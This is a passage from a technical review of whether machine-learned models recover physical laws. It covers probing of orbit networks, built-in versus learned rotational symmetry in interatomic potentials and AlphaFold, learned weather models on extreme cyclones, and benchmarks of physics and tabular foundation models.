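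The supernova simulation gives the best evidence that fine-tuning can also make a model seem to know something it had not learned before the test. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and the frozen readout's correlation with the energy was only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, so the network must have learned the energy during the test. Comparing the fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch, as in the Othello experiment, guards against this mistake.

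### A law that does not survive learning

It is hard to say in what sense a network has a law if it loses that law as soon as it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* defines a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a way of making predictions. On that definition, a law that disappears during fine-tuning was never part of the model's inductive bias. Whether the law survives also matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model for a new purpose.

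But fitting a linear readout is also a way of adapting a model, and it partly recovered the force. So it is fairer to say that the frozen network encodes something close to the force, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not use it.

The frozen readout, however, learned from 10,000 orbits, while the inductive bias probe gave the network 100 examples at a time. Fitting the readout to the same 100 examples, and comparing it with one fitted to an untrained network, would make the two tests much more comparable, but neither team reported doing so. Neither team edited the encoded force to see whether the predicted path changed, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board, so there is no direct evidence that the orbit network uses the force even for its original task.

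Both methods also require researchers to choose what to look for. A linear probe works only if they choose the right variable in the right form, and in Othello it took a second team to find it. The inductive bias probe requires them to specify only which inputs share a state, so labeling discs "mine" instead of "black" doesn't affect the result. Even so, researchers found the grouping by legal moves only because they thought to test for it.

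Neither method produces a written equation. A formula search can turn the predictions into one, but Internò and colleagues had to give it the distance and the two masses as inputs.

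## Symmetry built in or learned: molecules and proteins

Molecules provide one of the cleanest tests of whether scale can replace built-in structure, because researchers know one rule exactly. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and the force on each atom rotates with the molecule. A designer can build a network whose predictions always follow this rule, or train an ordinary network and measure how closely its predictions follow it.

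These networks are interatomic potentials, which take the elements and positions of the atoms and predict the energy V. The force on an atom is f = −∂V/∂r, which points in the direction where the energy falls fastest. Chemists can calculate the same quantities with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, but the computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take eight times as long. Learned potentials are much faster, and chemists use them to simulate how molecules and materials move.

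### What an equivariant layer does

Most potentials are message-passing networks. The network keeps a list of numbers for each atom, and every layer updates that list using a message from each neighbour within a few ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). In a plain network, the message depends on the three coordinates of the arrow between the two atoms. These coordinates change when the molecule rotates, so the network has to learn that the new coordinates describe the same arrangement of atoms.

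An equivariant layer handles arrows only in ways that survive turning. A simple version calculates a weight from the distance, which rotation cannot change, multiplies each arrow by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose an atom has neighbours at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the network has learned a weight of 3 for distance 1 and −0.5 for distance 2. The output is

3 × (1, 0, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 2, 0) = (3, −1, 0)

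A quarter turn moves the neighbours to (0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The distances and weights stay the same, and the output becomes (1, 3, 0), which is the old output after the same quarter turn. The output rotates this way for any weights, so training cannot break the symmetry.

But arrows alone lose information. If an atom has six identical neighbours, one on either side along each axis, the arrows cancel. More elaborate layers therefore carry higher-order features. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, which mix in a fixed way when the molecule rotates. Order 0 is a single number, order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders describe finer patterns of direction.

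The extra computation comes from combining these features. To keep the symmetry, the layer has to use a tensor product, which multiplies the components of one feature by those of another and adds the results with fixed coefficients. Computed directly, this takes a number of operations that grows as the sixth power of the highest order, according to *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), so going from order 2 to order 4 would take 64 times as much computation. Newer designs avoid most of this. The network eSEN, for example, rotates each pair of atoms so that the neighbour lies along a fixed axis, where most of the terms vanish. But equivariant layers still consist of many small operations, which graphics processors run less efficiently than the large matrix multiplications of a transformer.

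### Four architectures and 34 million molecules

The strongest evidence for building the symmetry in comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on 34 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a public set of quantum-chemical calculations. Each network processed each molecule once. The researchers varied network size and the amount of data, and recorded the lowest error each design reached for a given amount of compute.

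For every design, the error fell as a power of compute, E = F·C^(−g), where C is the compute in PFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). The last column of the table is calculated from g, since halving the error takes 2^(1/g) times the compute.

| Network | What its messages use | F | g | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw coordinates of arrows | 0.928 | 0.142 | 132 times |
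| EGNN | Arrows, combined equivariantly | 0.775 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.488 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Features of order 2 and above | 0.703 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

When data was the bottleneck, the exponents were 0.31, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75, in the same order. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also made its curve steeper. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, which reflects the equivariant networks' inefficiency.

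They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding a penalty to its loss for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used the data slightly more efficiently, but its exponent for compute stayed at about 0.14. Because it now processed six molecules instead of one, its error at the same compute was about 6^0.14, or 1.3, times higher. In a separate run that passed over 1% of the data 100 times, rotated copies stopped the plain network from overfitting, but the exponent was again 0.14 and the gap to eSEN kept growing.

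### Where the steeper curve overtakes

Suppose a cheaper network has constants F₁ and g₁, and a more structured one has F₂ and g₂, with g₂ larger. The two errors are equal when F₁·C^(−g₁) = F₂·C^(−g₂), which gives

C* = (F₂/F₁)^(1/(g₂ − g₁))

For example, eSEN starts with a higher error than GemNet-OC but improves faster with compute. The ratio of their F values is 0.703/0.488 = 1.44 and their exponents differ by 0.148, so the curves cross at 1.44^(1/0.148), or about 12 PFLOPs, which takes one modern graphics processor minutes. At a thousand PFLOPs, eSEN's error is about half of GemNet-OC's, and at a million it is less than a fifth.

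eSEN has lower error than the plain network above about a third of a PFLOP. Even if its F were ten times larger, it would overtake the plain network at about 2,300 PFLOPs. A larger F multiplies the error by the same factor at every scale, while the advantage from the exponent grows as C^(g₂ − g₁) and eventually outweighs any difference in F.

By the same calculation, the plain network would need 7 times as much compute as eSEN to match the error eSEN reaches with 1 PFLOP, and about 2.3 million times as much to match its error at 1,000 PFLOPs. Falling computing costs alone would not make up that difference.

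Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found no such widening gap. Their task was to predict how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. With C in single operations, the fits were

plain: 1.03/C^0.268, and equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

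The exponents agree within their margins of error, and the equivariant network's loss was about half as large throughout. The plain transformer would need about 13 times the compute to match that loss. Its slightly larger exponent implies that it would overtake the equivariant network at around 10²⁷ operations, but this figure is almost meaningless because it is so sensitive to the difference between the exponents. If that difference were 0.042 instead of 0.032 and nothing else changed, the transformer would overtake at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

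Even the factor of 13 may shrink in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. They expect plain networks to be easier to run efficiently. They also found that training the plain transformer on rotated copies of the data for thousands of passes made it as data-efficient as the equivariant one.

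### Plain networks that keep up

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed much more than the rotational symmetry. They gave an almost unmodified language-model transformer each atom's element and coordinates, with no list of which atoms were neighbours. They trained their largest model, with a billion parameters, on about four million OMol25 molecules and compared it with a small eSEN of six million parameters that used roughly the same number of operations. On molecules with compositions absent from the training data, the transformer's average energy error was 118 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), against 130 for eSEN. Its force error was higher, at 18.4 meV per ångström against 13.0. The transformer was faster, taking 17 milliseconds for a system of 100 atoms where eSEN took 26.

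Kreiman and colleagues tested the symmetry by comparing the forces on a rotated molecule with the rotated forces on the original. The average cosine of the angle between them was above 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 8 degrees.

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, used an extra loss to teach a transformer rotational symmetry. A small second network takes the transformer's internal description of a molecule and a rotation, and predicts how the transformer would describe the rotated molecule. Training penalises errors in this prediction. With a million training molecules, the force error was 255 meV per ångström, against 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies. Both errors are high because training was short. The comparison overstates the new loss's advantage for larger models, since the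 transformers trained on rotated copies got worse as they grew, which suggests they had not trained properly.

After much longer training, their largest model reached a force error of 14.7. The equivariant networks in the same comparison did better:

| Network | How it gets the rotational symmetry | Force error (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Kreiman and colleagues | Rotated copies | 18.4 |
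| Largest transformer of Elhag and colleagues | Extra loss | 14.7 |
| eSEN, small | Built in | 13.0 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in | 9.0 |
| eSEN, medium | Built in | 6.8 |

For the long runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave their transformer the distances between atoms, which rotation leaves unchanged. The input therefore supplied some of the structure that the method was meant to do without.

The strongest evidence for learned symmetry comes from the Point-Edge Transformer (PET). It is a message-passing network that applies attention among an atom's links to its neighbours, as a language model does among words. It has no built-in rotational symmetry and is trained on rotated copies of its training structures. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a 190-million-parameter version on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like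 molecules and protein fragments. It had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. They estimate that the two networks used about the same training compute.

On a benchmark for finding stable materials, a version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924, about the same as eSEN's 0.925. Bigi and colleagues averaged this version's predictions over a grid of rotations, which restores most of the symmetry after training, but they report that this significantly changed only one of the measures.

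The remaining asymmetry can still change a result. One symmetric arrangement of titanium atoms is unstable at low temperature, but an exactly equivariant network predicts zero force on every atom in it, so a search for a stable structure never leaves the starting point. PET's small errors pushed the atoms out of their starting positions, and the structure collapsed into a more stable one. This helps in a search for the stable structure but is a problem when studying the symmetric one.

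Abbott and colleagues then trained versions of PET with 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters to predict more complicated quantities, such as the electron density around each atom. With few exceptions, the larger versions were more accurate and closer to exact equivariance. For the most intricate components of the electron density, though, the symmetry error fell three- to fourfold and the rest of the error fell almost as much, so the symmetry error still mattered in the larger models.

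Exact symmetry can also limit how well a model generalises. Abbott and colleagues trained PET and an equivariant network called MACE on a single arrangement of 64 gold atoms, then tested both on 99 others. Each gold atom's surroundings are close to a symmetric arrangement in which low-order features cancel. MACE generalised only to the parts of the answer whose order was no higher than that of its features. PET generalised to all parts, up to order 6. A version of MACE with features of high enough order did so too, but it was slower.

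### AlphaFold drops its geometry

DeepMind's protein-structure models moved from built-in to learned symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation. Its structure module compares points defined relative to these bodies, so rotating the whole protein doesn't affect the calculation. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, replaced this module with a diffusion module that works directly on atom coordinates, starting from random positions and removing the noise in steps. It learns the symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training structures.

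Removing the rigid bodies let one network predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small drug-like molecules, most of which have no natural equivalent of the amino-acid frame. It also let DeepMind drop the penalties it had used to prevent chemically impossible bonds.

The new module sometimes gets a molecule's handedness wrong. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, mirror images that can act very differently in the body. On a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained a handedness error, even though the network receives a reference structure with the correct handedness and DeepMind ranks predictions with such errors lower. The module also sometimes makes atoms overlap, and it tends to predict ordered structure in parts of a protein that are disordered. DeepMind reduced this last problem by training on predictions from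 an earlier AlphaFold, in which these regions appear as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 2 avoided mirror-image errors in proteins by building each amino acid from a template with the correct handedness. AlphaFold 3 gave up this built-in chemistry, which is more specific than a symmetry of space. Losing rotational symmetry does not explain the errors, because no rotation turns a left hand into a right one. The change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about equivariance in general, since DeepMind changed the data, the range of molecules and the training method at the same time.

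### How far the results conflict

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a model to discover symmetry, especially at scale. Kreiman and colleagues and the PET studies suggest that a model can learn it well enough. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plain network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out transformers because they were unstable when scaled up for this task, so their plain curve describes one simple message-passing network. If the fitted curves above held at the compute Kreiman and colleagues used, about 85,000 PFLOPs, that network's error would be about 25 times eSEN's. The transformer Kreiman and colleagues trained had 1.4 times the force error of the small eSEN and a lower energy error.

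Comparing the four networks also doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all obey the rotation rule exactly, yet their exponents run from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is only 0.03 higher than that of the plain network, which has no built-in symmetry. Most of the gain seems to come from how finely a layer can describe angles and directions. PET can describe them finely through attention between neighbouring links, without tensor products, which may be why it keeps up with eSEN.

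The comparison by Kreiman and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because the small eSEN is a modest baseline. The medium version reaches a force error of 6.8. Their transformer also trained on the same four million molecules many times, while the networks in the scaling study saw each of 34 million once, so the best design may differ between the two settings.

Computational efficiency also depends on how it is measured. An equivariant network often needs fewer operations for a given accuracy, but it performs them more slowly. PET needs more passes through the training data than equivariant networks, but runs faster once trained. Someone who trains once and simulates for months will value that speed more than someone who trains often.

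On present evidence, building in rotational symmetry is a safe choice when data or compute is limited, and models that do so still clearly lead on OMol25 forces. The evidence that this lead must widen with scale is much weaker. To test it, researchers would need to fit scaling curves for PET and eSEN on the same data, with compute measured in hours.

Networks that drop the rotation rule usually keep other built-in structure. PET's predictions stay the same when a molecule is shifted or its atoms are renumbered, and it assumes that distant atoms matter little. To explain why designers keep these two symmetries, Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies a network would need to learn each symmetry, assuming that energies change noticeably over about 0.1 ångströms. Rotations need about 20,000 copies. Reordering 30 neighbours would need 30 factorial, or about 10³². Shifts would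 need infinitely many, or about a million in a small repeating crystal cell.

The estimate for reordering is probably too pessimistic. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer has no built-in assumption about distance. In one test, they also gave its atoms an artificial order, which the model had to learn to ignore. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, under 5% of the model's error.

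Energy conservation is harder to teach than symmetry, because there is no simple set of altered copies to train on. A network that predicts forces directly, without deriving them from an energy, is two to three times faster, but its forces can add energy to a simulated molecule out of nothing. Kreiman and colleagues saw this drift in their transformer, and it disappeared after they fine-tuned the model to derive its forces from the energy. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for early training, followed by forces derived from an energy.

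### Whether a learned symmetry is a law

The rotation rule fits the definition of a law because it is short and holds for every molecule. It also has consequences that follow without fitting to data. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that a system whose energy does not depend on its orientation conserves angular momentum. If a learned potential breaks the rule, a simulated molecule can start to spin by itself.

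But the rule leaves the energy largely undetermined. An energy that falls as 1/r with the distance r between atoms obeys it, and so does one that falls as 1/r⁴. The symmetry limits which laws are possible, but quantum mechanics determines the energies in the training data.

Rotational symmetry is also easier to learn than most laws. The range of possible rotations is limited, so 20,000 rotated copies can cover it, leaving no orientation far from those seen in training. Something close to a table of cases would be enough. As Bigi and colleagues point out, a network that learned about shifts in the same way would fail as soon as a molecule moved outside the training range. The designers of the successful plain networks also knew the rotation rule and supplied it through rotated copies or an extra loss, so the networks did not find it unaided.

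There is some evidence that these networks learn a more general rule. Elhag and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of 100 molecules before and after a rotation, and found that a single transformation accounted for most of the change in all of them. A table with separate entries for each molecule would not behave like this, but the extra loss had trained the network towards such a transformation.

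An experiment by Kreiman and colleagues comes closer to recovering a law. They assigned made-up energies to real molecular shapes, summing 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, where r is the distance between the atoms and α is 1, 2 or 4. They trained transformers on the total energy alone and measured how attention between two atoms fell with distance. With little data and small models, the exponents they estimated from the attention were wrong but increased with the true ones. With more data and larger models, the estimates came closer to the true values but were still slightly too low, particularly for the larger exponents. Scale therefore moved a general-purpose network towards a short formula that it had not been given. However, the researchers had to know to fit a power of distance, and the attention pattern does not prove that the network calculates the energy that way. They report a similar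 decay in the model trained on real energies, close to 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones. Those are the powers for electrical force and energy, but attention is neither, so the match may be a coincidence.

A law should also hold where there are no training data, but learned potentials can fail badly there. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) simulated a simple crystal using potentials that were free to give low energies to absurd arrangements of atoms. In one of the larger crystals, all four simulations eventually left the region around the stable arrangement, and more training data made little difference. Adding a simple term that raises the energy far from the training data and is zero near it substantially changed this behaviour.

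## Learned models of weather and fluids

Physicists have had the equations of fluid motion since the nineteenth century, so forecasters can compare a learned weather model with one that has those laws built in. A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each, and updates them in short time steps. At each step, it uses Newton's second law to calculate how pressure differences, gravity and the Earth's rotation change the wind, and it keeps account of mass, heat and water. Many processes, such as the updraught in a single thundercloud, are smaller than a box, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas called parametrisations, which are a major source of error.

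A purely learned model replaces the equations and the parametrisations with one network:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physical model to observations. Sampled every six hours, the years 1979 to 2015 give about 54,000 snapshots of a million grid points each. Physics therefore enters through both the training data and the starting state of each forecast, which usually comes from a numerical system.

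In 2024, Kochkov and colleagues at Google described NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps a solver for the large-scale equations of motion and replaces the parametrisations with a trained network. The solver is differentiable, which makes it possible to compute how each network parameter affects the forecast error several steps later. They reported forecasts competitive with purely learned models up to ten days ahead and with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to fifteen. However, NeuralGCM did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

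### Learned forecasts overtake the physics ensemble

Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, to see how uncertain the weather is. The physics-based ensemble at ECMWF, known as ENS, has long been the benchmark. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compares it with WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned ensemble that Google DeepMind built with US and British forecasters. The learned model scored significantly better on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time up to 15 days. Its three-day forecasts were as good as those ENS made 26 hours closer to the event, and at seven days the advantage was 30 hours.

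For tropical cyclones, the learned model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ENS. Forecasting a cyclone's peak winds had been harder, because ERA5 and similar data are too coarse to capture them. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained the model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, about 10 megabytes of data compared with 20 terabytes of atmospheric fields. Three days ahead, its error in peak wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a high-resolution hurricane model run by the US weather agency, NOAA. Numerical models had taken about ten years to improve by that much.

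The physics models remain useful despite those gains. Adding Alet and colleagues' model to the weighted average of models that the US National Hurricane Center uses reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. At long lead times, the average of existing models still predicted intensity better than the learned model alone.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ENS on 178 cyclones. One of the learned models, DeepMind's FGN, uses the same kind of network as WeatherNext Cyclones but lacks the extra cyclone records. In 2025, FGN forecast position better than ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. However, it made the storms too weak, while the peak winds in ENS stayed within 10% of the reference.

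The weak storms still had a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. Cyclones with lower central pressure generally have stronger winds, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN's training objective scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward this relationship. But the rank correlation measures only whether deeper storms tend to be windier, so a model can reproduce it without predicting the right wind for a given pressure.

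In several comparisons, learned models remain weak on rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on storms that turned suddenly. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

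### Storms stronger than any in training

A model may fail on an extreme storm because its training data contained few of them or because it cannot extrapolate at all. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by controlling the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created gray swans by removing strong storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and training FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on the rest.

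The researchers trained five networks on each of five training sets. One contained the complete data. Another excluded every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. A control set excluded the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. The last two excluded strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hectopascals.

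The networks trained on all the data or on the control set followed the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks that had never seen a strong cyclone barely took the pressure below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started them from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day, all 255 of their forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. A forecaster would not have noticed the problem beforehand, because these networks matched the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

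Seeing equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics did not help these networks. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and the wind and pressure fields differ. Seeing strong cyclones in another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted intensification there, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore generalize to a new region, but not to tropical cyclones stronger than those in its training data.

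Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law directly. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, a cyclone's winds approximately satisfy

g·dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude and expresses the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 25 metres a second needs the pressure surface to rise by 1.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 50 metres a second needs 5.4. The same short rule covers weak and strong storms, which is exactly what a network would need in order to extrapolate between them.

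ERA5 obeys the balance rule, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The network trained on all the data predicted Category 5 storms much better than the one trained without strong storms, but it followed the rule no more closely. Sun and colleagues infer that the second network failed on Category 5 storms because strong storms were missing from its training data, not because it broke the rule, and they doubt that enforcing the rule would fix the problem. Adding a penalty to the loss for breaking the rule might make the forecasts more consistent with it, but the rule alone does not determine how fast a storm will strengthen.

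This is strong evidence about FourCastNet. The researchers expect the result to apply to newer models, which learn in much the same way, but they tested only one model because the 25 training runs were already expensive.

### Artificial disturbances and the butterfly effect

Learned models do better in experiments on states that never occur in nature. Hakim and Masanam started Pangu-Weather from an average state of the atmosphere and added disturbances. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of waves that theory predicts. A small area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if they removed the moisture from the air. Sun and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models learn some dynamics instead of only memorising patterns. Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were unlike anything in the training data, but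 they were not extreme.

Learned weather models look less impressive on the growth of small errors. If forecast errors doubled every two days whatever their size, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would allow ten more doublings, or 20 extra days of useful forecast. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow much faster than large ones, because they begin in small, fast motions and spread to larger ones. Each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the previous one, so there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

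Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the butterfly effect in two physics-based models but in none of the learned models they ran at the usual time steps. In the learned models, small errors grew at the same slow rate whatever their size. According to earlier work they cite, NeuralGCM also lacks the effect even though it keeps a physics solver, so keeping a solver does not guarantee the effect.

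Researchers have also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One trained on ERA5 predicted the past with skill for 6.5 days, against 9.1 days for the future. This is surprising because friction and mixing smooth out fine detail, and reversing them magnifies it, including any errors, which should make backward prediction impossible over any useful period. When heat spreads, for example, a temperature ripple ten times finer fades a hundred times faster, so in reverse the finest errors grow fastest.

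Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, behaved like the learned weather models. Networks with the same architecture and loss, trained on all the variables at every simulation step, showed something close to the butterfly effect and failed when run backwards, as they should. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

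The four published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with a 24-hour step made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a 1-hour step did so for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew more like those of a physics-based model. Part of that loss of skill could come from running the network more often, since a 2-day forecast takes 48 one-hour steps and a 9.3-day forecast takes about nine one-day steps. The Lorenz experiment tests the cause more cleanly, because networks given only the slow variables still had slow error growth even at the shortest step.

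A learned weather model can be accurate because it lacks some of the physics. It learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small ones, which avoids the errors that simulating them would introduce. I don't think this alone prevents what it has learned from being a law, since the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature also ignores individual molecules. Such a law would cover large-scale weather over a few days, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing physics will matter more for climate projections and unprecedented storms.

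### Simulated fluids and a change of time step

Weather models learn from one planet, while the models tested in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* aim to cover many physical systems. Because the benchmark uses simulations, its designers could choose exactly how the test data differed from the training data. The eight systems included waves, turbulent flows and chemicals that react as they spread. Each model received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

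The 25 test conditions combine five levels of complexity in the starting pattern with five time intervals between frames. The models trained on three of these conditions: simple patterns with short intervals, medium with medium, and complex with long. Of three training mixtures of equal size, one gave the most weight to the simple condition, one weighted all three equally, and one gave the most weight to the complex condition. The table gives the average size of the error as a fraction of the true field.

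| Test condition | Mostly simple training data | Balanced | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combination of familiar settings | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Unfamiliar starting pattern | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Unfamiliar time between frames | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

Changing the mixture of data made little difference to the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The row for an unfamiliar time between frames is the most informative, because the equation is the same throughout the table. Training used every second, third or fourth frame of a simulation, and the test added every frame and every fifth frame. A model that had learned how a wave moves per unit of time could infer the interval from the five frames it received and adjust. But for the wave equation, errors were about nine times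 those on familiar conditions, even when the wave moved less between frames than in training.

Larger size and pretraining helped in some cases and hurt in others. The benchmark tested five architectures, each in three pretrained sizes and one version without pretraining, and trained all of them on its own data. The largest version was the best of the three sizes in 23 of the 40 pairings of architecture and physical system, but the smallest beat a larger version in a quarter of their comparisons. Pretraining made the medium-sized model worse in 37.5% of pairings. It improved one architecture, Poseidon, by 38% on decaying turbulence but tripled its error on a model of spreading populations. Larger versions also improved more on familiar conditions than on unfamiliar ones. When the time between frames was unfamiliar, the small models' errors averaged 4.2 times their errors on familiar conditions,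 and the large models' errors averaged 6.3 times theirs.

These results are evidence against the idea that making a model bigger is enough for it to extrapolate. They are weaker evidence about scaling data, because the training set stayed fixed at 600 simulations per system. The training conditions may also have contributed to the errors. Complex patterns always came with long intervals, so a network could use one as a sign of the other, much as a model trained only on water cannot tell mass from volume.

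### Tables of physical measurements

The same split between interpolation and extrapolation appears in models that have never trained on physics. A tabular foundation model fills in missing entries in a table, much as a language model predicts missing words, and handles a new table without further training. Most train on artificial tables generated from random chains of cause and effect. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these models with six methods that train afresh on each table, using tables generated from 316 physical equations.

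Each table had 50, 200 or 2,000 rows, with noise of 0%, 1% or 10%. The test rows came either from the same range as the given rows or from a range twice as wide, with the original range cut out. For example, a variable that ran from 1 to 5 in the given rows could run from −1 to 7 in the wider test.

The foundation models ranked best overall, and tuning the other methods did not close the gap. Outside the original range, though, the ranking became less stable and the methods tended to fail in the same way. On a swinging system that gradually comes to rest, the foundation models matched the oscillation where they had data, but their predictions went flat within about half a period after the data ended. The predictions settled near the correct resting point, which is better than repeating the last value.

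Tenachi and colleagues then looked for two features of physical laws. Without noise, a law gives one exact answer, so a good model's uncertainty should shrink as fast as its errors do. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the true values came to contain nearly all of them, so the models' uncertainty remained too large.

The other feature was units. The period of a small pendulum swing could depend on the pendulum's length, its mass and the strength of gravity, but only one combination of these has the units of time, √(length/gravity). Using the units leaves a single constant to find, while a model that ignores them has to learn a function of three columns. The foundation models' errors tracked the number of columns and showed no sign of using the units, which is unsurprising because the models receive numbers without units. The result shows that a good general bias for tables does not include this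 piece of physics, but not that training on physical data could never supply it.

### Would broader data close the gap?

A supporter of scaling can reply that the historical record covers only a small part of what the atmosphere can do. Sun and colleagues' results partly support this. The same network that failed on Category 5 storms predicted them fairly well once its training data included storms of similar strength, even when some of that data came from another ocean. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) studies the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was unprecedented there. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite the paper as a case of a model learning from similar events elsewhere. Alet and colleagues argue that training their model on cyclone records gets around the scarcity of extreme events.

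Simulations could extend the range further. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms from physics-based models to the training data, and *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) shows one way to make unusual storms. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal used gradient descent to find small changes to its starting state that would turn it west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and the method also worked on four other hurricanes.

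This would probably improve forecasts of extreme storms, but if the extra storms come from a solver for the known equations, the designer has supplied the law through the data, along with any errors in the solver's parametrisations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that developers usually average fine simulations down to a coarse grid before training on them, which removes the small motions again. The method also can't be used in a domain whose equations nobody knows.

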